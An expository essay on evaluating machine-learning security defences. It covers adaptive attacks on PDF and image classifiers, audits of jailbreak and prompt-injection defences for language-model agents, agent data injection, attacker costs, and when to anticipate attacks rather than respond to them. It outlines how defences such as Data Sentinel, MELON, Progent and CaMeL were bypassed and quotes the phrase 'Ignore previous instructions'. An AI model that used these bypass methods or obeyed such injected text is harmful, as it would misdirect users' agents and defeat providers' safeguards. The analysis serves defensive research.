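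A fairer test would set a cut-off date, give the designers every attack published before it, and let them simulate any others they could think of. The researchers would then freeze the defences and test them on attack families first reported after that date, using a fixed false-alarm rate and several training runs. At least one defence should be trained with simulated attacks and at least one without, to show how much the simulation helped. If the researchers also measured beforehand how far each later family was from the nearest earlier one, they could see whether detection falls with distance or drops for any new family, however close.

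Piet and colleagues came close to this with jailbreaks. Their detector lost far less performance over nine months than Zaro's detectors did on unseen families, but they did not separate new kinds of jailbreak from variants of old ones.

Such a test would be hard to run well. Each field has few families of attack, and Zaro could draw conclusions about only four. If a language model was trained on recent web pages, its training data may already describe the "future" attacks, so researchers would need a model trained before the cut-off. Attackers may also have used a technique for years before anybody reported it.

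Software would be the easiest place to begin, because public records give a date for each flaw. Stone already knew about the later attacks when estimating that companies could have prevented half of the zero-days in early 2022. To test the estimate, analysts could spend a fixed amount of time searching for variants of the flaws repaired in one year, then seal their list. A year later, they could count how many of the newly exploited zero-days were on it.

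## Do defences designed in advance survive an attacker who studies them?

An attacker who knows how a defence works can adjust a familiar attack until it succeeds, as spammers did when they added noise to their images. Designers are at a disadvantage because they have to commit first. Once a company has released a filter, an attacker can study it for months and look for an input that beats it.

Most tests of defences reverse this order. Researchers publish a fixed collection of attacks, and designers then build defences and test them on it. Suppose there are two filters and three possible attacks, with these success rates for the attacker:

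| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Filter B | 30% | 35% | 40% |

On a benchmark that contains only attack 1, filter A looks fifteen times better than filter B. But an attacker who knows which filter he faces would use attack 2 against A and succeed 90% of the time, or attack 3 against B and succeed 40% of the time.

If *L*(*d*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*, the benchmark measures *L*(*d*, *a*₀) for an attack *a*₀ chosen in advance, but the designer needs to know the maximum of *L*(*d*, *a*) over every attack available to the attacker. That maximum is at least as high as the benchmark result and may be much higher.

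### A PDF detector that seemed robust

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presents an early example. A PDF is organised roughly as a tree of labelled parts, and the detector uses only which paths through the tree a file contains. Malicious files often have a path to code that runs when someone opens the document, and often lack ordinary paths, such as the one for the page count. In laboratory tests the detector caught 99.88% of malicious files.

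Šrndić and Laskov then attacked the classifier themselves. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about it and could add harmless content to a malicious file but not remove anything, because removal might stop the malicious code from working. They found decision trees, which classify a file by a series of yes-or-no questions, so easy to evade that they advised against using them for security.

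Šrndić and Laskov also tested an imitation attack against support vector machines. They took the file that the classifier most confidently judged harmless and copied all of its paths into the descriptions of 5,000 malicious files. A linear classifier's detection rate fell to about 50%. A nonlinear classifier missed 28 of the files before the attack and 30 after it. Šrndić and Laskov give the attack's success rate as 0.025%, although the two additional misses are 0.04% of the 5,000 files.

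They had no rigorous explanation for this result, but they suspected that the nonlinear classifier transformed its input in too complicated a way for an attacker to work backwards from the answer to the changes he needed.

Biggio and Roli state that this explanation was wrong. The attack suited linear classifiers, in which each added path changes the score by a fixed amount, so adding many harmless paths usually lowers it. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of a path depends on what else is in the file, and the same paths may barely change the score. The attacker has to find out which additions matter for his file, and he can use the gradient to do this.

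Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues used the gradient in this way in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013) and found that PDF malware detectors "can be easily evaded". The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors were vulnerable. It also notes that attacks on PDF detectors are typically restricted to adding content, so the attacker needed no powers that the 2013 test had denied him.

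The nonlinear classifier resisted imitation, which would help against an attacker who tried nothing else. But this result showed almost nothing about how the classifier would perform against an attack designed for it. Assuming that the attacker had full knowledge did not prevent the mistake, because the imitation attack used that knowledge only to choose which harmless file to copy. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should compare systems under the same worst-case assumptions, which in practice means testing each system against an attack built for it.

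Šrndić and Laskov later examined PDFrate, a deployed detector, and reported in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* that even simple attacks substantially reduced its accuracy. PDFrate's designers had proposed a countermeasure, but it worked only if the attack exactly matched the one they had anticipated.

### Two audits of image classifiers

The same thing soon happened on a larger scale in research on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted and that claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, for example by adding a processing step that prevented an attacker from computing the gradient. The researchers replaced such steps with smooth approximations, or averaged over any randomness, and defeated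 six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

Designers learned from this that they had to test their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues audited 13 newer defences, most of which had been published with such tests. The team designed a separate attack for each defence and got past all 13. The original designers had tried to adapt their attacks, but not hard enough.

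Adversarial training was the main exception. The version by Mądry and colleagues was among the nine defences in the 2018 audit, and it held up. This training repeatedly exposes the model to attacks designed against it before anyone deploys it. Certified defences also hold within their stated limits. Attackers who study a defence therefore don't always defeat it, but both of these approaches protect against only narrow kinds of change.

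### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) carried out a similar audit of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They think these defences were tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. Many designers reused lists of old attack prompts, and others ran general-purpose attack programs without adapting them to the defence.

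The audit covered 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues looked for attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and a competition that drew over 500 people. For each defence, they chose an automated method they expected to work well.

| Approach | Defences | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against each |
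| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters before or after the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
| A hidden test that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; 95% against MELON |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In AgentDojo, for example, MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. The table does not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues largely kept each designer's own test conditions. They checked all the successful attacks by hand, since automatic graders can be fooled too.

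Data Sentinel detects attacks by asking a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has presumably taken control. Its designers prepared for adaptive attackers by training the model against simulated ones that tried to avoid detection. The attack that beat it redefined the assigned task instead of openly overriding it, so the model carried out the attacker's task while appearing to carry out its own. A designer who simulates an adaptive attacker still has to decide what an attack might look like, and here the simulation was too narrow.

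The defence MELON runs an assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as caused by outside text. Attackers who didn't know the design succeeded 76% of the time, because some attacks happened to work only in the first run and so went undetected. Attackers who knew the design could aim for this deliberately, and they succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

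The automated evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. A defence that withstands an automated search may therefore still fail against people. The comparison slightly favours the contestants, since hundreds of them competed against one program, but a popular product faces many more than 500 potential attackers.

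Nasr and colleagues think that no test can prove a defence is secure, even if the test fails to break it. Anderson made the same point about tiger teams.

### System-level defences under an adaptive attack

All 12 of these defences depend on a model to resist or recognise malicious text. System-level defences such as CaMeL and FIDES instead use ordinary software to check the assistant's actions.

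However, most of the published evidence for out-of-band defences also comes from fixed attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the same kind of evidence had made the 12 earlier defences look strong. They therefore ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list from the user's request and can widen it as the assistant gathers more information.

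This policy-writing model is an obvious target. The adaptive attack tried to get it to permit a malicious action by presenting the action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. The test covered three parts of AgentDojo, with both the assistant and the policy writer running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives the average attack success over three runs.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
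|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks succeeded on average 25.8% of the time without a defence, 4.2% with Progent, and 2.6% with Progent when the attacker adapted to it. Progent's designers had reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

These numbers are encouraging but weak evidence. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the standard attack, so he should never do worse than it. He did worse on Slack, which suggests the adaptive attack was poor. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant to deceive the policy writer also made the assistant less likely to obey. The 2013 test of the nonlinear PDF classifier had the same weakness. In banking, the attack success rate nearly doubled. The researchers dismiss the 1.8-point rise as within one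 standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure. The office tasks cannot be used to judge Progent, because no attack worked there even without a defence.

They acknowledge most of these limits and call the result preliminary. They also work for a company that builds security tools based on the same approach. Nobody has yet tested a system-level defence with nearly as much effort as went into the 2025 audit.

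### Data forged to look trustworthy

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness that most of these defences share. When an assistant reads an email, it receives some data that it has reason to trust, such as the sender's address supplied by the email service, and some that anyone could have written, such as the body. In an *agent data injection*, the attacker writes text that the model mistakes for trusted data, without giving the assistant any instructions. For example, part of a stranger's email might look to the model like a separate email from Alice, a colleague of the user.

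The assistant then does what the user asked, but using false information. If the user has told it to follow up on anything from Alice, it follows up on the attacker's message.

In an SQL injection, the attacker has to reproduce the database's punctuation exactly, and software can neutralise the few characters that matter. A language model has no exact rules for where one item ends and the next begins, and Choi and colleagues found that even rough imitations of the punctuation often worked. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 31% and 43% of the attacks on one common data format succeeded.

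The attacks also worked on products in use. Three browser assistants clicked on things the attacker had chosen. The attacks could also make three programming assistants, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, run an attacker's commands or accept malicious code without reviewing it. These assistants ask the user for approval by default, but the explanation they gave relied on the same forged data, so even a careful user would probably have approved. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

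Choi and colleagues then tested seven kinds of defence in AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. The benchmark's existing 935 injected instructions hardly ever worked. They succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence and at most 0.7% with one. A designer who tested only on these would have found nothing left to fix. The results for 108 data injections were very different:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Why they succeeded |
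|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | The model took forged data for real data |
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% | The text contained no instructions to detect |
| Second model that compares actions with the request | 45.4% | The actions did match the request |
| Plan fixed before reading outside data | 40.7% | The plan stayed the same, but the details in it were false |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% | Forged entries still counted when the assistant processed a whole list |
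| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | The quarantined model extracted false values |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% | A programming error removed the record of where data came from |
| Progent | 22.2% | The permissions did not cover every value that the attacker could forge |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | |

The filter missed all 108 data injections. Most of these defences are based on the assumption that the important boundary is between instructions and data, and that little risk remains once the model has planned its actions without reading the attacker's text or a filter has found no hidden instructions. The attack exploits that assumption, because a false sender or price can misdirect an assistant even when it follows only its user's instructions.

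Strict CaMeL withstood the attacks because it tracks even the indirect influence of untrusted data, for example when an email's content determines which branch of a program runs. But it completed only 36.5% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 86.5% for the undefended assistant. The test also favoured strict CaMeL, because Choi and colleagues had extended its policies to cover the final answer given to the user. They used the same 108 attacks against every defence, and none was designed specifically for strict CaMeL.

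### Three ways to fail

These cases involve three different outcomes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some defences fail inside their own adversary model: the attacker wins while respecting every limit the designer assumed. The gradient attack on nonlinear PDF classifiers only added content, as the designers had assumed an attacker would. Most of the defences in the 2025 audit also failed this way, as did CaMeL with its normal policies, although CaMeL's fault lay in its implementation rather than its design. A guarantee about a design protects users only if programmers implement the design correctly. Defences that fail this way need repair or replacement, and a stronger test before release might have exposed the problem.

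Other defences work as their designers promised but fail because the attacker does something the adversary model left out. Šrndić and Laskov had assumed that an attacker starts with a malicious PDF and adds harmless content. In the same year, Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) reported in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb* that *reverse mimicry* easily defeated detectors that examine a PDF's structure. The attacker hides malicious content in a harmless file, which keeps most of its original structure. A plan fixed in advance failed similarly against data injection, which didn't require the attacker to change the plan. More testing under the old assumptions would not have revealed either problem, so the designer has to widen the adversary model.

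When the designer has not stated the adversary model clearly, it can be hard to tell whether a defence has failed or the attack was outside its scope. A filter that misses all 108 attacks has failed completely if it was meant to stop outsiders from misdirecting the assistant, but forged data is outside its scope if it was meant to find hidden instructions. A designer who never states the purpose can excuse any failure by saying the filter was not built for that attack.

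A defence can also withstand attacks but reduce the system's usefulness more than users will accept. Strict CaMeL lost more than half of the tasks that the undefended assistant could complete. Choi and colleagues also tried removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text. This stopped nearly all data injections in the common data format, but the models' accuracy fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, partly because web addresses and file names contain the same characters. Nobody has measured how much loss users would tolerate. A company might accept strict CaMeL for an assistant that makes payments, but an office worker whose assistant refuses most requests is likely to switch the protection off.

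How much a defence reduces task completion also depends on the model. With GPT-5.2, an assistant defended by Progent completed 81.4% of the tasks, only five percentage points fewer than the undefended assistant. With the small Qwen model, Progent reduced completion of the Slack tasks under attack from 47.5% to 20.8%. Better models may therefore make some system-level defences practical without any change in their design.

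### What a higher cost to the attacker is worth

Designers can reply that a defence is useful even if it only makes attacks take more effort. Biggio and colleagues claimed only this benefit for early design.

The 2025 audit does not refute this reply. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and they say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also concede that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results show that the original claims of near-zero attack success were wrong, but do not show how much harder the defences make an attack.

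Whether the extra cost deters anyone depends on the price of an attempt, so the same defence can be effective in one product and nearly useless in another. Suppose a defence reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 0.05%, so the attacker needs 2,000 attempts on average instead of two. If each attempt is an automated email that costs a tenth of a cent, his cost rises a thousandfold, but only to $2, which he would hardly notice. If the provider closes his account after each failure and a new account costs $5, he has to spend about $10,000, and many attacks would no longer be worthwhile.

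Additional attempts also don't all help an attacker equally. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, used as a programming assistant. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They describe such a failure rate as climbing towards certainty, but the attacker still failed more than a third of the time after a hundred attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred, so some targets must have been much harder than others. These figures support the designers' reply better than a single success rate would, though a determined attacker could easily make more than a hundred attempts.

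Making attacks harder helps least when attackers can reuse what they find. The first person to break a widely used filter may spend weeks on it, but anyone can then copy the working prompt from a website such as JailbreakChat. The average effort per attack falls with every copy until the defender notices and changes the filter. Added difficulty also matters little when one success is enough to do irreparable harm and the attacker is a government or a criminal group that has the resources for the search.

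## How should effort be divided between anticipation and response?

*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes anticipation, which lengthens the time an attacker needs to break a defence, from response, which shortens the time the defender needs to notice the attack and repair the system. If a defence holds for an average of *P* days and then takes *R* days to repair, it is open to attack for *R*/(*P* + *R*) of the time. A filter that holds for 30 days and takes three days to repair is open for about 9% of the time. Doubling the 30 days or halving the three days would reduce this to just under 5%.

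On this measure alone, a company should work on whichever delay takes less effort to change. But the measure leaves out how much harm an attacker can do while the defence is open to attack, and it treats the two delays as independent, which they may not be.

Barth and colleagues found that a defender who survives each attack, sees it, and can move defences quickly can eventually do almost as well by learning from attacks as by planning ahead. They recommend reacting to attacks only for the parts of a company that meet these conditions. AI products need to be divided in the same way. An email assistant might meet all three conditions when it sorts messages but none when it makes payments.

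### Surviving the first attack

When a spam filter misses a message, the recipient loses a few seconds and the filter's owner can use the message as a training example. An agent that can pay bills or delete files may do damage that nobody can reverse. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google researchers who found web pages with hidden commands telling AI assistants to delete every file on the user's computer. The researchers thought these simple commands were unlikely to work. If one did, a user without a backup could not recover the files, even if the developer learned from the incident.

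Attacks on agents can also reach many people at once. Thousands of customers may use copies of the same agent, and an attacker who finds a working prompt injection can email it to all of them before the developer hears about the first victim. In Barth and colleagues' model, the defender can adjust after every attack, but these thefts would all fall in the first round, before any adjustment.

If 10,000 agents obey such an email and each pays the attacker $2,000, the loss is $20 million. If the developer had limited unapproved payments to $20 a day per agent and stopped the attack within a day, the loss would be at most $200,000. The limit doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed, but it lets the company survive long enough to learn from it. Backups and a waiting period before large payments work the same way. None of these measures helps with stolen information, because nobody can recall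 a confidential document once an attacker has read it.

Chat assistants fall in between. Most jailbreaks produce text that does limited harm, so the provider can study them and retrain the model. But one detailed answer about making a weapon might help someone kill people, and Peng and colleagues would not leave such cases to rapid response alone.

### Seeing the attack

Spam that a filter misses arrives in people's inboxes, where they can see it and report it with one click. When an intrusion detector misses an attack, the company may never find out, since it was relying on the detector to catch attacks. Users who jailbreak a model are also unlikely to report it, because they got what they wanted.

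Agents are even harder to monitor. The EchoLeak attack was hidden from the user, and the actions that follow an agent data injection look normal in the log. If developers record where each piece of data came from, they have a chance of finding the cause later.

Defenders may get some warning from failed attempts. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed machine learning systems with millions of users, and report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that they seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full access to the software and models. They therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after it receives several suspicious inputs. This works less well if the attacker can practise elsewhere. For example, an attacker who can open an account with an email assistant can test injections on their own inbox, then send the victim only the one that works.

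### Changing the defence quickly

Sangfor can update its guardrail within a day of confirming a new threat, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak fully. This is partly because Sangfor replaces a small classifier in front of the customer's model, whereas Microsoft had to change how a large product handled outside content.

Evtimov and colleagues explain that a model can be slow to replace because other programs come to depend on its outputs. For example, a photo service might store a list of numbers that a model computed for each picture and compare these lists to find similar pictures. A new model's numbers would not be comparable with the old ones, so the service would have to run both models until the new one had processed enough pictures. Evtimov and colleagues found that exploitable flaws in models often persisted for long periods for reasons like this.

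They recommend leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can replace as soon as they learn of a new attack. The 2025 audit by Nasr and colleagues showed that such defences are fairly weak, but one that changes every day may still be useful against attackers who copy published prompts. A company needs to design the system with replaceable defences from the start to have this option.

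The quickest response to an attack on an agent is to withdraw one of its permissions. A developer who runs the agent on their own servers could turn off payments for every customer within minutes, provided that they built a switch for this and customers can manage without payments for a while. If the agent runs on customers' devices, the developer may have to wait for customers to install an update.

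### When a stricter filter makes recovery harder

Anticipation can also make it take longer to recover from an attack. Sethi and colleagues studied *restrictive* classifiers, which accept only inputs that closely resemble the legitimate examples in the training data. These classifiers are harder to evade, but the inputs that evade them look almost exactly like legitimate ones. The defender then has trouble detecting the attack and cannot easily retrain, because nothing in the data separates the two classes any more. Recovery may require finding new features and collecting new data.

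Their simplest example can be worked out by hand with ten yes-or-no features per input. The legitimate training example has "yes" for all ten, and the malicious one has "no" for all ten. A simple classifier that checks one feature accepts 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, so a random guess gets past it half the time. Only one of those 512 is identical to the legitimate example. A restrictive classifier that checks all ten features accepts only that one input. If an attacker gets past the simple classifier by changing only the feature it checks, the defender can respond by checking another. This response doesn't work against an attacker who gets past the restrictive classifier, because that attacker's input matches the legitimate example on every feature.

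Sethi and colleagues then simulated an attacker who could only send inputs and see whether the classifier accepted them. They used two synthetic datasets and one of mouse movements, which websites can use to tell people from bots. To estimate how easily a defender could notice the successful attacks, they trained 50 more models, each on a random half of the features. An input counted as detectable if at least a quarter of these models disagreed with the rest about it.

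| Data | Classifier | Attacks that got through | Share of these that were detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 2 features | Restrictive | 56% | 0% |
| Invented, 2 features | Ordinary | 89% | 85% |
| Invented, 10 features | Restrictive | 4% | 0% |
| Invented, 10 features | Ordinary | 99% | 28% |
| Mouse movements | Restrictive | 88% | 0% |
| Mouse movements | Ordinary | 99% | 14% |

Attacks on the restrictive classifier also came closer to the legitimate data. Between 23% and 67% of them fell inside a tight boundary around that data, compared with at most 10% of attacks on the ordinary classifier.

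Sethi and colleagues conclude that a restrictive classifier can be a bad choice in the long run, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. Out of 100 attempts with two features, 56 got past the restrictive classifier and were undetectable, compared with 13 for the ordinary one. For mouse movements, the numbers were almost the same, at 88 and 85. With ten features, the restrictive classifier did far better, with 4 compared with 71, though the few attacks it let through were hard to recover from.

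The simulated attacker also had an easy task, since any accepted input counted as a success. A real spammer has to get an advertisement through the filter, so sending an exact copy of a legitimate email would achieve nothing. The warning applies best where imitation is itself the goal, as when a bot is built to pass as a human visitor to a website.

The researchers' proposed remedy is to hold some features in reserve. They trained the deployed classifier on a random half of the features, so attackers could not learn the value of the other half by probing it. Across five datasets, accuracy on ordinary data fell by less than five percentage points. The deployed classifier was no harder to evade, and about 99% of attacks still got past it. But on a dataset of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords), the detectable share of successful attacks rose from 19% to 56%, and a backup classifier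 trained on the reserved features missed only 47% of the attacks. The benefit was smaller for mouse movements, where the detectable share rose from 0.2% to 7.5% and the backup classifier missed 65%.

Sethi and colleagues argue that keeping features in reserve does not break Kerckhoffs's rule, because the attacker may know that all the features exist and is misled only about which ones matter. But an attacker who learns which features are in reserve can imitate those too. The reserve also works only once, since attackers can start probing the second classifier as soon as the company deploys it. It is a reasonable addition to a defence that works without it.

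### What real attackers do

A company that anticipates attacks may spend money defending against ones that never come. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) criticise much of the research on adversarial examples on these grounds in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

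In slides for a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages simply differed from everything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been in use for decades.

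In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which would miss the time the winners spent thinking. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

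Later evidence from phishing also points to simple tricks. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on 451,514 phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. These detectors look for pages that imitate the appearance of a known brand. Most did notably worse than their designers had reported on selected data. Attackers had removed the logo, changed its colours, or written "FACEBOOK" in capitals where the real logo has small letters. A detector that identifies the brand from the logo has nothing to compare if the logo is missing. Other pages were less crude and imitated legitimate logos closely enough to mislead the models. It is hard to tell from a finished page whether its author meant to fool a classifier.

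*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on intrusion detection are impractical because outsiders cannot see the model or how it responds to test queries, and because features of network traffic depend on each other, which limits what an attacker can change. The paper considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack.

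These findings don't prove that sophisticated attacks never happen. A phishing page made with gradients might look like any other, and an undetected attack would not be in a database. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by admitting that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers can also do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep whichever helps most, and repeat. A defence that only hides the gradient would not stop this.

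Raff and colleagues raise a related doubt about published "real-world" cases, most of which they took from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In some, academics attacked a product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants. A designer who uses such a catalogue to choose which attacks to simulate should check that somebody would gain from each one.

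A company can fairly be accused of wasting effort if it makes its phishing detector robust to invisible pixel changes while a missing logo still defeats it. This isn't an argument against anticipation in general, since testing a detector on pages without logos takes little effort and a designer could have thought of it before any attacker did. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Those defences may be worth having, but a company should not rely on them to stop a better-informed attacker.

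Prompt injection weakens the charge further because it requires no mathematics. Google searched a public archive of billions of web pages for known patterns of injected instructions. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers saw malicious attempts increase over several months, though most were fairly unsophisticated. Many injections seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual website owners. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that the security company Forcepoint found working examples on public websites in the same period by searching for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions".

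Such searches probably miss the best attacks because they look for wording that researchers already know. Google's search also covered mainly static pages, such as blogs and forums, and left out social media. An attack like EchoLeak, which arrived by private email, would not appear in a web archive. The results suggest that serious attacks on agents were still uncommon on the public web, but the increase gives developers a reason to prepare before such attacks become common.

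### Automated search for flaws

AI systems that look for software flaws could change the balance between anticipation and response by reducing the time attackers need. Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If a model does this for them within hours, they may have a working attack before most users have installed the update. Phone makers took months to pass on ARM's patches in 2022 and 2023, and a similar delay would give attackers plenty of time.

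If attackers could break the filter from the start of this section after three days instead of 30, and repairs still took three days, it would be open half the time. To get back to 9%, the company would have to make each repair in about seven hours. Even Sangfor's fastest updates, at 16 hours, would leave it open about 18% of the time.

The evidence for such a change is indirect. GPT-Red did far better than human testers at finding prompt injections, so automated search can find attacks that people miss. But that test compared success rates, not speed, and it targeted a language model rather than ordinary software. Google's yearly counts of exploited zero-days show no upward trend from 2023 to 2025, but they would not show whether attackers exploited each flaw sooner after its discovery.

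If attackers do get faster, more of the work has to happen before deployment. Companies would also need protections that don't depend on someone noticing the attack first, such as payment limits and automatic updates.

Defenders can also run the same search. They have the source code and can fix what they find before any attacker sees the product. If both sides use the same tool, the remaining flaws are mostly ones it tends to miss, so the attacker will struggle to find them too. OpenAI had a further advantage with GPT-Red because outsiders did not have it.

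This reply is strongest for new software whose maker searches thoroughly. It is weaker for old products, because finding a flaw does not deliver the repair to users' phones. A stronger search tool may also appear after release, so the maker has to keep repeating the search. A programmer can remove a flaw from code, but a developer who finds an attack on a language model can usually only train the model to resist similar attacks. OpenAI did this with incomplete success. Automated search therefore strengthens the case for anticipation on both sides of the argument. For agents, it also strengthens the case for limits that hold when the model fails.

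### A division by case

The divisions of effort in the table below are inferred from this evidence. Nobody has tested them as a policy, and a particular product may differ from the typical one.

| System | Settle before deployment | Leave to response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Features that are hard to manipulate; a button for reporting spam; storage of raw messages for retraining | New wording and most new tricks | One missed message does little harm, users see it, and the owner can retrain quickly |
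| Intrusion detector | Logs that an intruder cannot erase; limits on which machines can reach each other; a second method of detection | Retraining on newly discovered kinds of attack | The detector may miss unfamiliar attacks without anyone noticing |
| Chat assistant | Strict controls on topics where one answer could do grave harm; a guard that engineers can replace separately | Most other jailbreaks | Most single answers do limited harm, and the provider can update its own servers |
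| Agent with tools | Minimal permissions; payment limits; backups; records of where data came from; a way to switch off each tool | New wording of injections; adjustments to filters | One success may be irreversible, reach many customers at once and go unnoticed |

The spam filter comes closest to meeting all of Barth and colleagues' conditions, so its owner can put most of his effort into response. Simulated attacks are still worth running when he chooses a model, because they take little effort and the models in the 2014 experiment performed very differently under attack. He has less reason to spend months preparing for a trick that no spammer has tried.

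The intrusion detector is harder to classify. Its owner can retrain it easily, but only after learning about an attack. Anticipating only disguised versions of known attacks would not solve this, since Zaro found that detectors could withstand those and still miss whole families of new attacks. The company may do better to spend its money on other ways of discovering intrusions and on limiting what an intruder who gets past the detector can reach.

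For the chat assistant, the provider divides effort by topic, anticipating attacks on the most dangerous topics and responding to attacks on the rest. Strict controls on every topic would annoy users and block innocent questions, while relying on response everywhere would mean acting on the most dangerous questions only after someone had got an answer. The provider has to decide in advance which questions need strict controls, and will sometimes be wrong. A guard that engineers can replace quickly makes such mistakes easier to correct.

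Agents need the most work before deployment, but much of that work is setting limits that don't depend on predicting attacks. The developer can start with few permissions and add more after learning from logs what customers need and how often people try to attack the agent. A chat assistant becomes an agent once its developer lets it send email, even if the model stays the same, so the developer should set its limits before turning that feature on.
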